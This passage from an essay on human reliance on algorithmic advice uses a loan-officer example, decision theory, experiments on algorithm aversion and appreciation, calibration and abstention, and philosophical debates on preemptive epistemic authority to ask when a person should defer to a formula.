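Suppose the algorithm gives the best prediction on 90% of files and the officer on 70%. The table shows what happens as outcomes become noisier.

| Chance that the best prediction comes true (*q*) | Algorithm's accuracy | Officer's accuracy | Algorithm's lead |
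|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| 0.8 | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| 0.7 | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| 0.6 | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The noise reduces the formula's lead from 20 points to nothing, but it never puts the officer ahead. It would reduce the officer's lead in the same way if he were the better judge, and it couldn't create a lead if the two gave the best prediction equally often. So the officer's reason to follow the formula has to be that it finds the best prediction more often than he does, not that lending is unpredictable.

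Algorithms become less accurate in less predictable settings. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* notes that they perform better at geometry than at games of chance, and better at games of chance than at forecasting human behaviour. The second column of the table covers this decline in accuracy, but whether to follow an algorithm depends on the last column.

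When the formula's lead is 4 points, always following it is still the most accurate policy, but the benefit is smaller. If consulting the formula took an hour per file, the officer might reasonably skip it on small loans.

A small lead is also hard to notice. Suppose the officer and the algorithm each assess 100 files and miss the best prediction independently of each other. They will disagree on about 34. With no noise, the algorithm will be right on about 27 of those and the officer on 7, a gap that anyone keeping score will notice. When *q* is 0.6, the algorithm can be expected to be right on about 19 and the officer on 15. In roughly one out of four such sets of 100 files, the officer will do at least as well as the algorithm by luck, and he could sincerely conclude that he doesn't need its advice.

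The calculation treats *a* as fixed, but it may change over a longer period. Noise may slow a person's learning of the best prediction from experience, while a formula fitted to 10,000 past loans can average much of the noise out. Noise might then widen the gap in *a* while making that gap matter less. Which effect is larger will depend on how much past data there is and whether the future resembles it.

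Difficulty can also widen or narrow the gap between the algorithm and the officer. Suppose a harder kind of file lowers the algorithm's chance of being right from 0.9 to 0.65 and the officer's from 0.7 to 0.65. The algorithm is then no more likely to be right than the officer.

Whether a person or a formula is likelier to be right may depend on what makes the task hard. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, use a scheme from the organisational researcher Robert Wood that defines a task's complexity by how many pieces of information it needs, how many steps it takes and how much either of these changes over time. More pieces of information should favour a formula, because people are bad at combining them. Change over time could make a formula inaccurate if it was fitted to the old conditions.

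Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on people making decisions with AI and found little sign that researchers had taken task complexity into account. They point out that a complex task may give people a better reason to rely on an AI system but may also make the system's mistakes harder to spot. In one experiment they cite, participants who saw more features of each case had more trouble detecting errors.

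### Harder pictures and heavier reliance

Bogert and colleagues used three crowd-counting experiments to test what people do when a task gets harder but contains no noise. The experiments had 1,500 participants, and the crowds in the photographs ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two differed in little except the number of people.

All the advice came from the same source, and only the label varied. Some participants read that it came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and others read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

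In the first experiment, people moved further towards the advice on hard pictures than on easy ones, whichever label they saw. The weight of advice rose by about 0.13 under the crowd label and about 0.17 under the algorithm label. On easy pictures, it was about 0.11 higher under the algorithm label than under the crowd label.

In the second experiment, the same people saw both labels, and the algorithm label had no clear effect on easy pictures. Its effect was about 0.04 larger on hard pictures, and the difference was almost the same in the third experiment. The finding that people rely more on algorithms as tasks get harder is therefore consistent, but the extra reliance specific to algorithms is small. Most of the increase was a greater willingness to take advice from any source.

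That willingness was sensible. People were less accurate on the hard pictures and knew it, since they also reported less confidence. When your own guess gets worse and you have no reason to think the adviser's has worsened as much, moving further towards the advice is justified.

The small preference for the algorithm is harder to assess. Participants had not seen how accurate either adviser had been, and averages of large crowds are often very accurate, so the labels alone gave them little reason to prefer the algorithm. They may have assumed that a program would be better at counting thousands of heads, which is plausible but was only a guess.

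In the third experiment, half of the advice gave a number twice as large as the true one. On average, people gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it was labelled as coming from a crowd and a little over 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Going by the coefficients that Bogert and colleagues report, this reduction almost disappeared on the hard pictures. People could apparently tell that 40 was too many for a photograph of 20 people, but not that 8,000 was too many for a photograph of 4,000. This fits the worry that people are less able to notice an adviser's mistakes when a task is difficult.

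Bogert and colleagues cite two sets of experiments by other researchers that found different patterns. Difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithms in one set, while in the other people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely. They also dropped 14 of the more than 500 participants in their first experiment for always taking the advice completely or always ignoring it. Some of those 14 may have been the people who deferred most.

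### Noisier forecasts and lighter reliance

People seem less likely to use even the best possible algorithm in domains where outcomes are harder to predict. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports this finding from nine studies with 4,820 participants.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of these studies. Participants faced forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but as the uncertainty rose it became less likely to give a perfect forecast, as any forecaster would. Participants then became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

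Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between being exactly right and being off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. Someone who feels this way will take risks for a chance of being exactly right.

Suppose a manager has to forecast next quarter's sales. The algorithm's forecast is always off by 10 units. The manager's own forecast is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half, an average error of 12. If the manager's displeasure grows in proportion to the error, the algorithm is the better choice. But if it grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a displeasure of √10, or about 3.2, every time. The manager's own forecasts cause 0 half the time and √24, or about 4.9, the other half,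 which averages about 2.4, so the manager will prefer them even though their average error is larger.

In a predictable domain, people aren't tempted to choose their own forecast over the algorithm's, because the algorithm is already nearly perfect. In a noisy domain it no longer is, so people who think their own forecast has a better chance of being exactly right will choose it. Chicago Booth reports that participants did think this, though some of them may have been wrong about their chances.

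Preferring a better chance of an exact answer can be reasonable when only an exact answer wins, as in a competition to guess the number of sweets in a jar. It is much harder to defend when losses grow in proportion to the error. In one experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than they paid for other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. They were free to spend their own money that way, but a manager who applies the same preference to a company's stock will leave the company with larger inventory costs in the long run, and it has no reason to share that preference.

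The evidence for diminishing sensitivity is mixed. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, a representative survey, found no sign of it in how many errors people would accept from algorithms. People's appetite for risk also didn't predict how many errors they would accept. The survey's result may not directly conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti's, because the survey was about the number of wrong verdicts and theirs was about how far a forecast misses.

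The results on difficulty and noise can both be right because the experiments changed different things. An algorithm could in principle count even 5,000 heads exactly, so making the picture harder to count gave participants more reason to doubt themselves than to doubt the algorithm. In Dietvorst and Bharti's studies, more uncertainty meant that the algorithm would visibly miss more often. For example, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, they compared outcomes that followed an equation with outcomes that were partly random.

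Bogert and colleagues compared the algorithm with a crowd, while Dietvorst and Bharti's participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms as Tasks Become More Difficult*, explains that he chose the crowd deliberately, because people overrate their own judgement, which distorts any comparison between their opinion and an algorithm's. An officer might well trust a formula more than a committee of his colleagues but trust himself more than both.

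Diminishing sensitivity cannot fully explain the loan officer's case, though. His forecast on a single file is either right or wrong, so it cannot be a near miss. Another of Dietvorst's findings fits this case better. Chicago Booth reports that participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it.

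On the noisiest files in the table, the algorithm is right 58% of the time. An officer who expects an algorithm to be right 75% of the time will reject its advice and be right 54% of the time. No person or algorithm could reach 75% on those files, because even the best possible predictions would be right only 60% of the time.

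## What to do when the algorithm's reliability is itself unknown

In the examples so far, someone knows how often the formula is right. A real loan officer may not know this, and the conditions that make lending hard to judge can also make a formula hard to check. The formula's record from calmer years may no longer apply if interest rates have just doubled, and a new formula has no record until defaults start to appear, which can take years.

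An algorithm's unknown reliability is a serious objection to the argument for following it on hard judgements. Under that argument, the officer is excused only if he has reason to believe that the formula does better than he does, and the uncertainty that makes him want advice may also leave him without that reason.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under *risk*, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. Under *uncertainty* they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight's example of risk is the champagne trade. A producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion do, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials.

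Irreducible noise can be a risk in this sense. If a bank knows that about ten of a hundred similar applicants will default, it can set its interest rate to cover them without knowing which ten. But if the bank doesn't know whether its formula is any good, making more loans doesn't solve the problem. The bank uses the same formula on every application, so the formula's flaws don't average out as chance defaults do.

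Knight thought the distinction made no difference to how someone should act in a single case. In his view, a person who knows that an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each, still has to bet as if the chances were equal. Later theorists disagreed.

### Why a good record may not last

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. He calls this the stable-world principle in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist excerpt from his 2022 book. The principle would explain why such algorithms succeed at chess and face recognition, and why they may fail when the future differs unexpectedly from the past.

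His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms, picked 45 and fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 to 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official weekly figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). At that point, the evidence for relying on it looked excellent.

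Swine flu then broke out in the spring of 2009. The model relied on flu's usual winter timing and missed the outbreak. Google raised the number of search variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates with a one-line rule called the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share of visits for flu will equal the latest weekly figure from the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google by 0.38. Flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits in an average week, so always predicting zero would have been off by about 1.8 points.

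Those errors were calculated from the CDC's final figures, which nobody had when the forecasts were due. With the initial reports, which cover most of the same weeks, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, so the rule still leads, but by less than it does with the final figures.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for the result. Google's model reflected years of seasonal patterns, while the rule used only the latest figure and so adjusted within about a week. Many people also searched for flu symptoms because they had seen the news, not because they were ill. The first two versions of the model also became less accurate the longer they were in use.

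However, the recency heuristic is also an algorithm, and no human forecaster took part, so the result can't show that the loan officer should trust himself. Another of their examples comes closer to testing human knowledge. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm told researchers that they wrote off customers who had bought nothing for nine months. When used to predict who would buy again, this rule was wrong for 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. The two methods tied at an online CD shop. The managers' experience supplied a good rule, but the predictions still came from applying that fixed rule.

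It is also unclear whether the rule succeeded because it was simple. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that success depends on how quickly a method adapts. When the average level of flu jumps, a forecast that copies the last figure is wrong once and then catches up, while a model with the old average built in keeps making the same mistake. But designers can make complex models adapt too, and she notes that a highly complex one had recently won a major forecasting competition. The simple rule will also always lag behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. Moss, in a separate *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, adds that a forecast one week ahead comes too late to plan a response to an outbreak.

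Castle's version of the point is more useful to the loan officer. The complexity of the bank's formula matters less than whether conditions have changed since the bank fitted it and whether anyone has updated it. He should ask the same about his own judgement, which also comes from past loans.

### Choosing without knowing which algorithm you have

Suppose a bank installs a formula that answers a yes-or-no question about each file. The formula is right on either 90% of files or 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, and the bank's officer considers the two rates equally likely. He is right on 65% of files himself, and for now he can't tell one file from another.

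| | If the formula is good | If the formula is bad | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the formula | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Use his own judgement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Under expected utility theory, a person weights the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up and chooses the option with the highest total. If every right answer is worth the same, following the formula has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, against 65 for the officer's own judgement, so he should follow it.

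In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler described a more cautious decision-maker, who uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. This person works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If the officer can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 that the formula is good, the lowest expected utility of following it is 50. The lowest for his own judgement is 65, so he should ignore the formula.

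The two rules differ only if the officer doubts his own fifty-fifty estimate. If the bank had tossed a fair coin to decide which formula to install, he would know the probability, so his set would contain only that number and he should follow the formula under both rules. In general, if *r* is the lowest probability he takes seriously that the formula is good, the worst case for following it is 50 + 40*r*, which is above 65 whenever *r* is more than 0.375. An officer who is sure that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 should therefore follow the formula under either rule.

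Expected utility has the advantage of using everything the officer believes, including the possibility that the formula is good. An officer who meets many untested formulas over a career, half of them good, will get more files right by following them all than by ignoring them all. Maxmin can also lead to odd refusals. If a maxmin chooser is offered an even bet on red or on black from the urn with unknown numbers of each, and thinks either colour could be rare, they will refuse both bets, although at least one must be fair or better.

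The case for maxmin is that the fifty-fifty estimate may be worth very little. The officer split the difference because he had no idea, not because he had a record of similar formulas, and another officer with the same information might have said 20%. Basing a thousand loan decisions on such a number seems reckless. Under maxmin, it can also make sense to use more than one formula. Suppose the bank has two, and the officer knows that one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. If he uses only one, his worst case is 50%. If he uses each on half of the files, he can expect 70% whichever formula is better. That beats the 65% he gets on his own, so even the most cautious chooser would use the formulas.

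Some of the appeal of maxmin comes from the size of the possible loss. Over 1,000 files, a formula known to be 70% accurate will get about 700 right, while the untested formula will get either about 900 or about 500 right. If the bank would collapse with fewer than 600 right, the officer has an excellent reason not to follow the untested formula. But he would make the same choice by maximizing expected utility, once he counts the collapse as a very bad result, so he doesn't need a special rule for unknown probabilities.

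Maxmin's weakness is that its answer depends entirely on which possibilities a person admits. *Certified Decisions* (2025), a paper on when to adopt an analyst's recommendation, notes that someone who cares only about the worst case, and faces enough uncertainty, will always take the safe action. It then considers a compromise, a weighted average of expected loss and worst-case loss. If the officer gives the worst case weight *w*, following the algorithm is worth 70 − 20*w*, so he should follow it if *w* is below a quarter.

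Relying on the officer's judgment also carries risk. His 65% accuracy is itself an estimate, and if the economy has changed, he may now be right on only 45% of files. If he takes that possibility seriously, his worst case is lower than the formula's, so under maxmin he should follow the formula.

For an ordinary loan, where one mistake won't ruin the bank, I expect the average to be the better guide whenever the officer's probabilities are based on evidence, such as how similar formulas have done at other banks.

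When he has no evidence for them, he can do better than either rule by recording the formula's forecasts for a while without acting on them.

### What ten outcomes can tell him

Suppose he does this for ten typical files, and the formula turns out to be right on eight. A good formula would produce any particular sequence of eight hits and two misses with probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043. For a bad one the figure is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Since he began by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

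probability that the formula is good = 0.0043 / (0.0043 + 0.00098) ≈ 82%

The accuracy he should expect from the formula rises from 70% to about 83%. Each hit multiplies the odds that the formula is good by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so a miss shifts the odds much more than a hit does.

| Right out of 10 | Probability that the formula is good | Expected accuracy |
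|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 52% |
| 7 | 33% | 63% |
| 8 | 82% | 83% |
| 9 | 98% | 89% |

He should keep to his own judgement if the formula got seven of the ten outcomes right, but follow it if it got eight. One more correct outcome changes the decision this sharply because he allowed for only two kinds of formula. If he had started by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, he would expect the formula to be right 67% of the time after seven hits and 75% after eight, and would follow it in both cases. With only ten outcomes, his starting assumptions still affect what he should do.

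A cautious officer can learn too, if he updates every probability in his set. Suppose he starts out thinking that the chance of a good formula is somewhere between 20% and 80%. In the worst case, the formula's advice has a 58% chance of being right, so he declines to follow it. If the formula is then right in eight of ten cases, the 20% becomes about 52%, the worst case rises to 71% and he should follow. But if his set includes a probability of exactly zero, no record will persuade him, because updating can't raise a probability of zero.

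Noise makes it take longer to tell a good algorithm from a bad one because it brings their accuracy closer together. On files so noisy that a good formula is right only 58% of the time, a useless one is still right 50% of the time. Six correct answers in ten, a typical result for the good formula, would raise the probability that the formula is good from 50% to only 55%. Reaching the 82% that ten outcomes gave before would take around 115 outcomes.

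### Outcomes that come late or never

The officer may wait years for those 115 outcomes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. By then the bank may have replaced the formula or the economy may have changed, and the record will reflect the old formula or old market conditions.

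A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose the officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, and the formula's forecasts are right for 54 of the 60. That looks like the 90% formula. But its accuracy over all 100 applicants could be anywhere from 54%, if it was wrong about everyone he refused, to 94%, if it was right about all of them. His own accuracy of 65% falls inside that range, so even with 60 outcomes he can't be sure whether he or the formula is more accurate.

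A loan officer most needs to know how reliable a formula is when he disagrees with it, but he sees whether an applicant repays only if he makes the loan. He can therefore find out who was right when the formula predicts a default and he lends anyway, but not when it predicts repayment and he refuses the loan because he expects a default.

The outcomes the loan officer does see can also mislead him, because he didn't choose whom to approve at random. Suppose he approves applicants with poor files only if they impress him in an interview. If he is any good at interviewing, these people will repay more often than others with equally poor files. The formula's predicted default rates for poor files will then look too high, even if they are right for applicants in general. A new formula fitted to these loans would underestimate the risk of lending to applicants with poor files. The bank could correct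 this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to get the same kind of information.

People can draw the wrong lesson even from complete feedback. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports experiments with standardised maths questions in which people expected an AI to do worse on questions that humans find harder. But a question's difficulty for humans had no correlation with how well the AI did on it. Someone who sees the AI solve a difficult problem may therefore wrongly conclude that they can trust it on all the easier ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* that people use a general-purpose language model through one interface for tasks on which its reliability differs. This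 makes the mistake easy to make.

### What can stand in for a track record

An officer who can't build up a record himself may find that someone else has tested the formula. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that people should not defer to an AI on questions outside the area in which it has been validated, or when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors. This seems right, but it leaves open how closely the test conditions must match those in which the AI is used. Google's engineers tested their flu model on real data from the same country and the same source, but it still failed a year later during an out-of-season epidemic, because the test period hadn't included one. Similarly, testing a credit formula during a boom doesn't show how well it works in a recession.

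The measure of success also matters. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each forecast is off by ten. So the flu model's correlation of 0.97 was weaker evidence for it than it sounded. The officer would learn more from a test that compared the formula's errors with his own, and with those of a simple rule, on recent files from his bank.

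An algorithm can also help by indicating which of its answers to trust. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the algorithm is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose the formula is right on 90% of one half of the files and 50% of the other, as before, for 70% overall, but now it also gives the correct confidence level for each file. If the officer is right on 65% of each half, he can follow the formula on the first half and use his own judgment on the second, and he will get 77.5% right overall.

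His own confidence needs to be calibrated too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that if it is, he maximises his accuracy by switching to the AI's answer whenever his confidence in his own answer is no higher than the AI's accuracy. An officer who applied this rule while feeling 95% sure of forecasts that are right 65% of the time would hardly ever switch.

Calibration is more valuable with language models, but harder to take for granted. Lange observes that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt by which people recognise a doubtful human expert. A trustworthy statement of confidence would supply that signal, but a model can word a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Wolczynski and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Kalai and others, attribute part of the problem to developers optimising these systems to always answer, even when the answer is unlikely to be correct. They also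 cite considerable research on training models to recognise and express uncertainty. People still have to check whether such training has worked for a particular model and task, by collecting the answers the model gave with 90% confidence and counting how many were right. This check requires known outcomes, so calibration can't entirely replace a track record. But it lets people use a record of many past questions to judge the answer to a new one, provided that the new question resembles them.

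A simpler signal is *abstention*, where the algorithm gives no advice when its answer is likely to be poor. If the formula gave no advice on the half of files where its confidence is only 50%, the officer would again get 77.5% right, without having to interpret percentages. The drawback is that the designer has to choose when the formula withholds advice. A trainee who is right on 40% of files would do better with the 50% advice than with none.

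Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to an adviser that sometimes abstains. They analysed data from 455 participants who made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice and never learned whether they were right. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the middle decisions they saw only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

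Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes abstained accepted this final advice 53.3% of the time, against 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the course of the experiment, acceptance fell among the self-rated experts who always got advice, but held up, without rising, among those whose AI sometimes abstained.

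Abstention did not detectably raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, as it might have if they had taken silence on some questions as a sign of quality on the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues think it spared the experts some of the effort of weighing advice, and these participants did report less mental effort. But in their analysis, this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gap in acceptance, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

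The experiment can't show that abstention makes advice more reliable, because the AI abstained at random and all its advice was good. Participants were still justified in trusting the remaining advice more, since they had read that the AI gave advice only when it could help. But its abstentions were in fact unrelated to the quality of its advice. A bank that buys an abstaining formula should therefore check that the formula's forecasts are less accurate on the files where it abstains, by recording the forecasts it would have made and comparing them with what happened.

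## How much weight the person's own evidence should keep

When the loan officer and the formula disagree, he has to act on one answer, but he can be more or less confident in it. His own reading of the file is evidence against the formula's answer. Philosophers disagree about whether he should still count that evidence once he knows the formula's answer and knows that the formula is more reliable than he is.

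### Combining two answers

Suppose the formula is right on 85% of files and the officer on 65%, and that he knows both figures, as he often won't. Repayment and default are equally likely beforehand, both judges are as accurate about good borrowers as about bad ones, and their errors are independent. They now disagree about an applicant. Either the formula is right and the officer wrong, which has probability 0.85 × 0.35 = 0.2975, or the reverse, which has probability 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.0975. Bayes' rule then gives:

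probability that the formula is right = 0.2975 / (0.2975 + 0.0975) ≈ 75%

When he and the formula disagree, he should act on the formula's answer, but with 75% confidence instead of 85%, because his own opinion is also evidence. By the same reasoning, when they agree, their shared answer is about 91% likely to be right.

Suppose the worker labelling photographs has to decide whether a picture shows a bicycle. She can see plainly that it does, and she is 99% sure. An algorithm that is right about 95% of such pictures labels it as not showing one.

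probability that the algorithm is right = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

She should keep her answer. Her confidence should fall from 99% to 84%, which might justify a second look at the picture but not switching to "no".

Under the same rule, therefore, the officer should defer and the worker should refuse. The rule compares how accurate the person and the algorithm are on cases like this one. It does not mention whether the task is uncertain or objective, and the task's difficulty matters only because it usually goes with a difference in accuracy.

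But the worker's 99% has to be calibrated. If people who feel that sure are right only 90% of the time, the algorithm has a 68% chance of being right and she should follow it.

The assumption of even odds matters too. If 90% of applicants repay, the probability of default is only about 25% when the formula predicts a default and the officer predicts repayment, so he should make the loan. Most credit formulas already account for how rare defaults are, but an officer should still ask how often the formula is right when it predicts a default, not just how often it is right overall.

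### When both make the same mistakes

The officer and the formula will often be wrong about the same people, because they use the same file. The table keeps their accuracies at 65% and 85% and changes only how often both are wrong.

| Files on which both are wrong | Files on which they disagree | Formula right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (independent errors) | 39.5% | 75% | 91% |
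| 10.7% | 28.6% | 85% | 85% |
| 15% (he is wrong whenever the formula is) | 20% | 100% | 81% |

The more his errors overlap with the formula's, the less his dissent counts against its answer and the less his agreement counts for it. In the middle row, he agrees with the formula on 71% of the files it gets right and 71% of those it gets wrong. His opinion then carries no information about whether the formula is right, so he should be 85% confident in its answer whatever he thinks of the file. In the bottom row, the formula is never wrong when he disagrees with it, so his dissent should make him more confident in its answer.

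Overlap changes how confident each person should be, but no amount of it reverses what either should do. At any level of overlap, the formula is right in at least 70% of its disagreements with the officer, and the algorithm is right in at most 17% of its disagreements with the worker.

The same holds for numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way. Suppose neither the person nor the algorithm tends to guess too high or too low. If the person's typical error is *p*, the algorithm's is *a*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the weight of advice that makes the average squared error smallest is:

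weight = (*p*² − *rpa*) / (*p*² + *a*² − 2*rpa*)

Someone guessing the size of a crowd might typically be off by 200, and a counting program by 100. If their errors are independent, the program's estimate should get a weight of 0.8 and the person's guess 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the program's weight should be 1, so the person should copy its estimate. In general, the person's own estimate adds nothing once the correlation reaches *a*/*p*, the program's typical error divided by the person's.

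When two people are equally accurate and err independently, the formula gives each person's estimate a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use this as the benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, and note that people usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, which makes them less accurate. In one of their experiments, 202 participants guessed how much a person in a photograph weighed and then saw the advice "163 pounds". They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

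Even the higher figure was too low, although the gap between the two looks like a bias towards algorithms. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. If those guesses were typically as good as the participant's own, the best weight to give the advice was 415/416. This holds even if everyone's guesses share some error, because a shared error affects the participant's guess as much as it affects the average.

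### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

*Preemption* is the view that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces the idea to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, which Linda Zagzebski extended to belief. In her version, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces one's other reasons and is "not simply added to them". Under this view, a person can remember what they thought before but has to stop using it as a reason.

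The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. An authority, by definition, gets more answers right than you do, so adopting its verdicts lowers your error rate to match its own. If you sometimes let your own reasons override them, you will do worse, because you will mostly be replacing better answers with worse ones. Raz concluded that only complete preemption brings a person's performance up to the authority's level.

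If the officer's disagreements with the formula all look alike to him, he gets the most files right by following it every time, as Raz says. Weighing the evidence also leads him to follow it every time, since 75% is more than half. The track-record argument is about which answers to give, so it doesn't favor either method here.

They differ on what he should believe. Under preemption, he should be 85% confident that the formula is right, whatever his own opinion. But if his errors are independent of the formula's, the formula is right on only about 30 of every 40 files where he disagrees with it. At 85% confidence he would expect 34, so he will be overconfident in the formula on those files and underconfident on the files where he agrees with it.

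This difference in belief can lead to different actions when the decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so that it should lend only if repayment is at least 80% likely. The formula predicts repayment and the officer disagrees. If he concludes that repayment is 85% likely, he lends. If he concludes that it is 75% likely, he refuses the loan or asks a colleague to look at it.

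Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* also defends preemption with an argument directly about belief. A pupil, Sara, learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not, which conflicts with her everyday experience. Einstein has almost certainly considered that kind of experience already, and he is far better at judging what it proves. If Sara weighs her own experience alongside his verdict, her confidence will differ from his at least slightly, and any difference is probably a mistake. She may be counting the same evidence twice, or giving weight to something he knows to be irrelevant.

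Grundmann is describing the middle row of the table. If everything the layperson knows has already gone into the expert's verdict, and the expert has weighed it properly, the layperson's opinion adds nothing. He accepts that this doesn't hold if the layperson has reason to think they have evidence the expert lacks, if the expert is relying on reasons from outside their field, or if the same evidence could reasonably support different conclusions. He considers these cases atypical.

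On the *total-evidence view*, the authority's verdict is strong evidence to add to one's own. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that we should never believe preemptively, though she also denies that we should always add an authority's reasons to ours. Jäger, more moderately, allows preemption when, for example, the layperson has no idea and the authority is known to be highly reliable, but he objects to making it a general rule because authorities aren't omniscient.

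Jäger illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the tour by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, and gave him a different route. The instructor then took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. The instructor may well have known better, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the same calculations.

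Agreement also causes trouble for preemption. Katherine Dormandy argues that when you have an independent reason for something an authority believes, your reason and the authority's belief together support it better than the authority's belief alone. The first row of the table supports her, with 91% for a shared answer and 85% for the formula's alone. Preemptionists reply that this risks counting the same reason twice, though Jäger finds it far from clear how to spell out that objection. The table suggests one way to do so. If the officer is impressed by a high salary that the formula has already weighted properly, the salary adds nothing once he knows the formula's answer. Dormandy's argument therefore works only for reasons that still make a difference once the authority's belief is known.

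So preemption is right about the middle row, and the total-evidence view is right about the first. An officer who weighs all his evidence correctly will get both rows right, because he will give his own opinion no weight when it deserves none. The total-evidence view is therefore the better account in principle, and the main argument for preemption is that people may weigh their evidence badly.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, offers a different defence, based on trust. In his view, someone who trusts a speaker doesn't weigh all the other evidence as a precaution, just as someone who trusts a babysitter doesn't install cameras around the house. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a person can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. The argument also seems harder to apply to a credit formula, because the officer wrongs no one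 by rereading the file, whereas a friend who says "trust me" may have a complaint if you check up on them.

### Absurd advice

Preemption is hardest to defend when an authority's verdict is absurd. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills could stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann points out that this is difficult to reconcile with preemption. Preempted reasons have no weight, so however many the patient has, they cannot outweigh the doctor's verdict. He compares this to learning that a red light is shining on objects that look red. However vividly red they look, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour.

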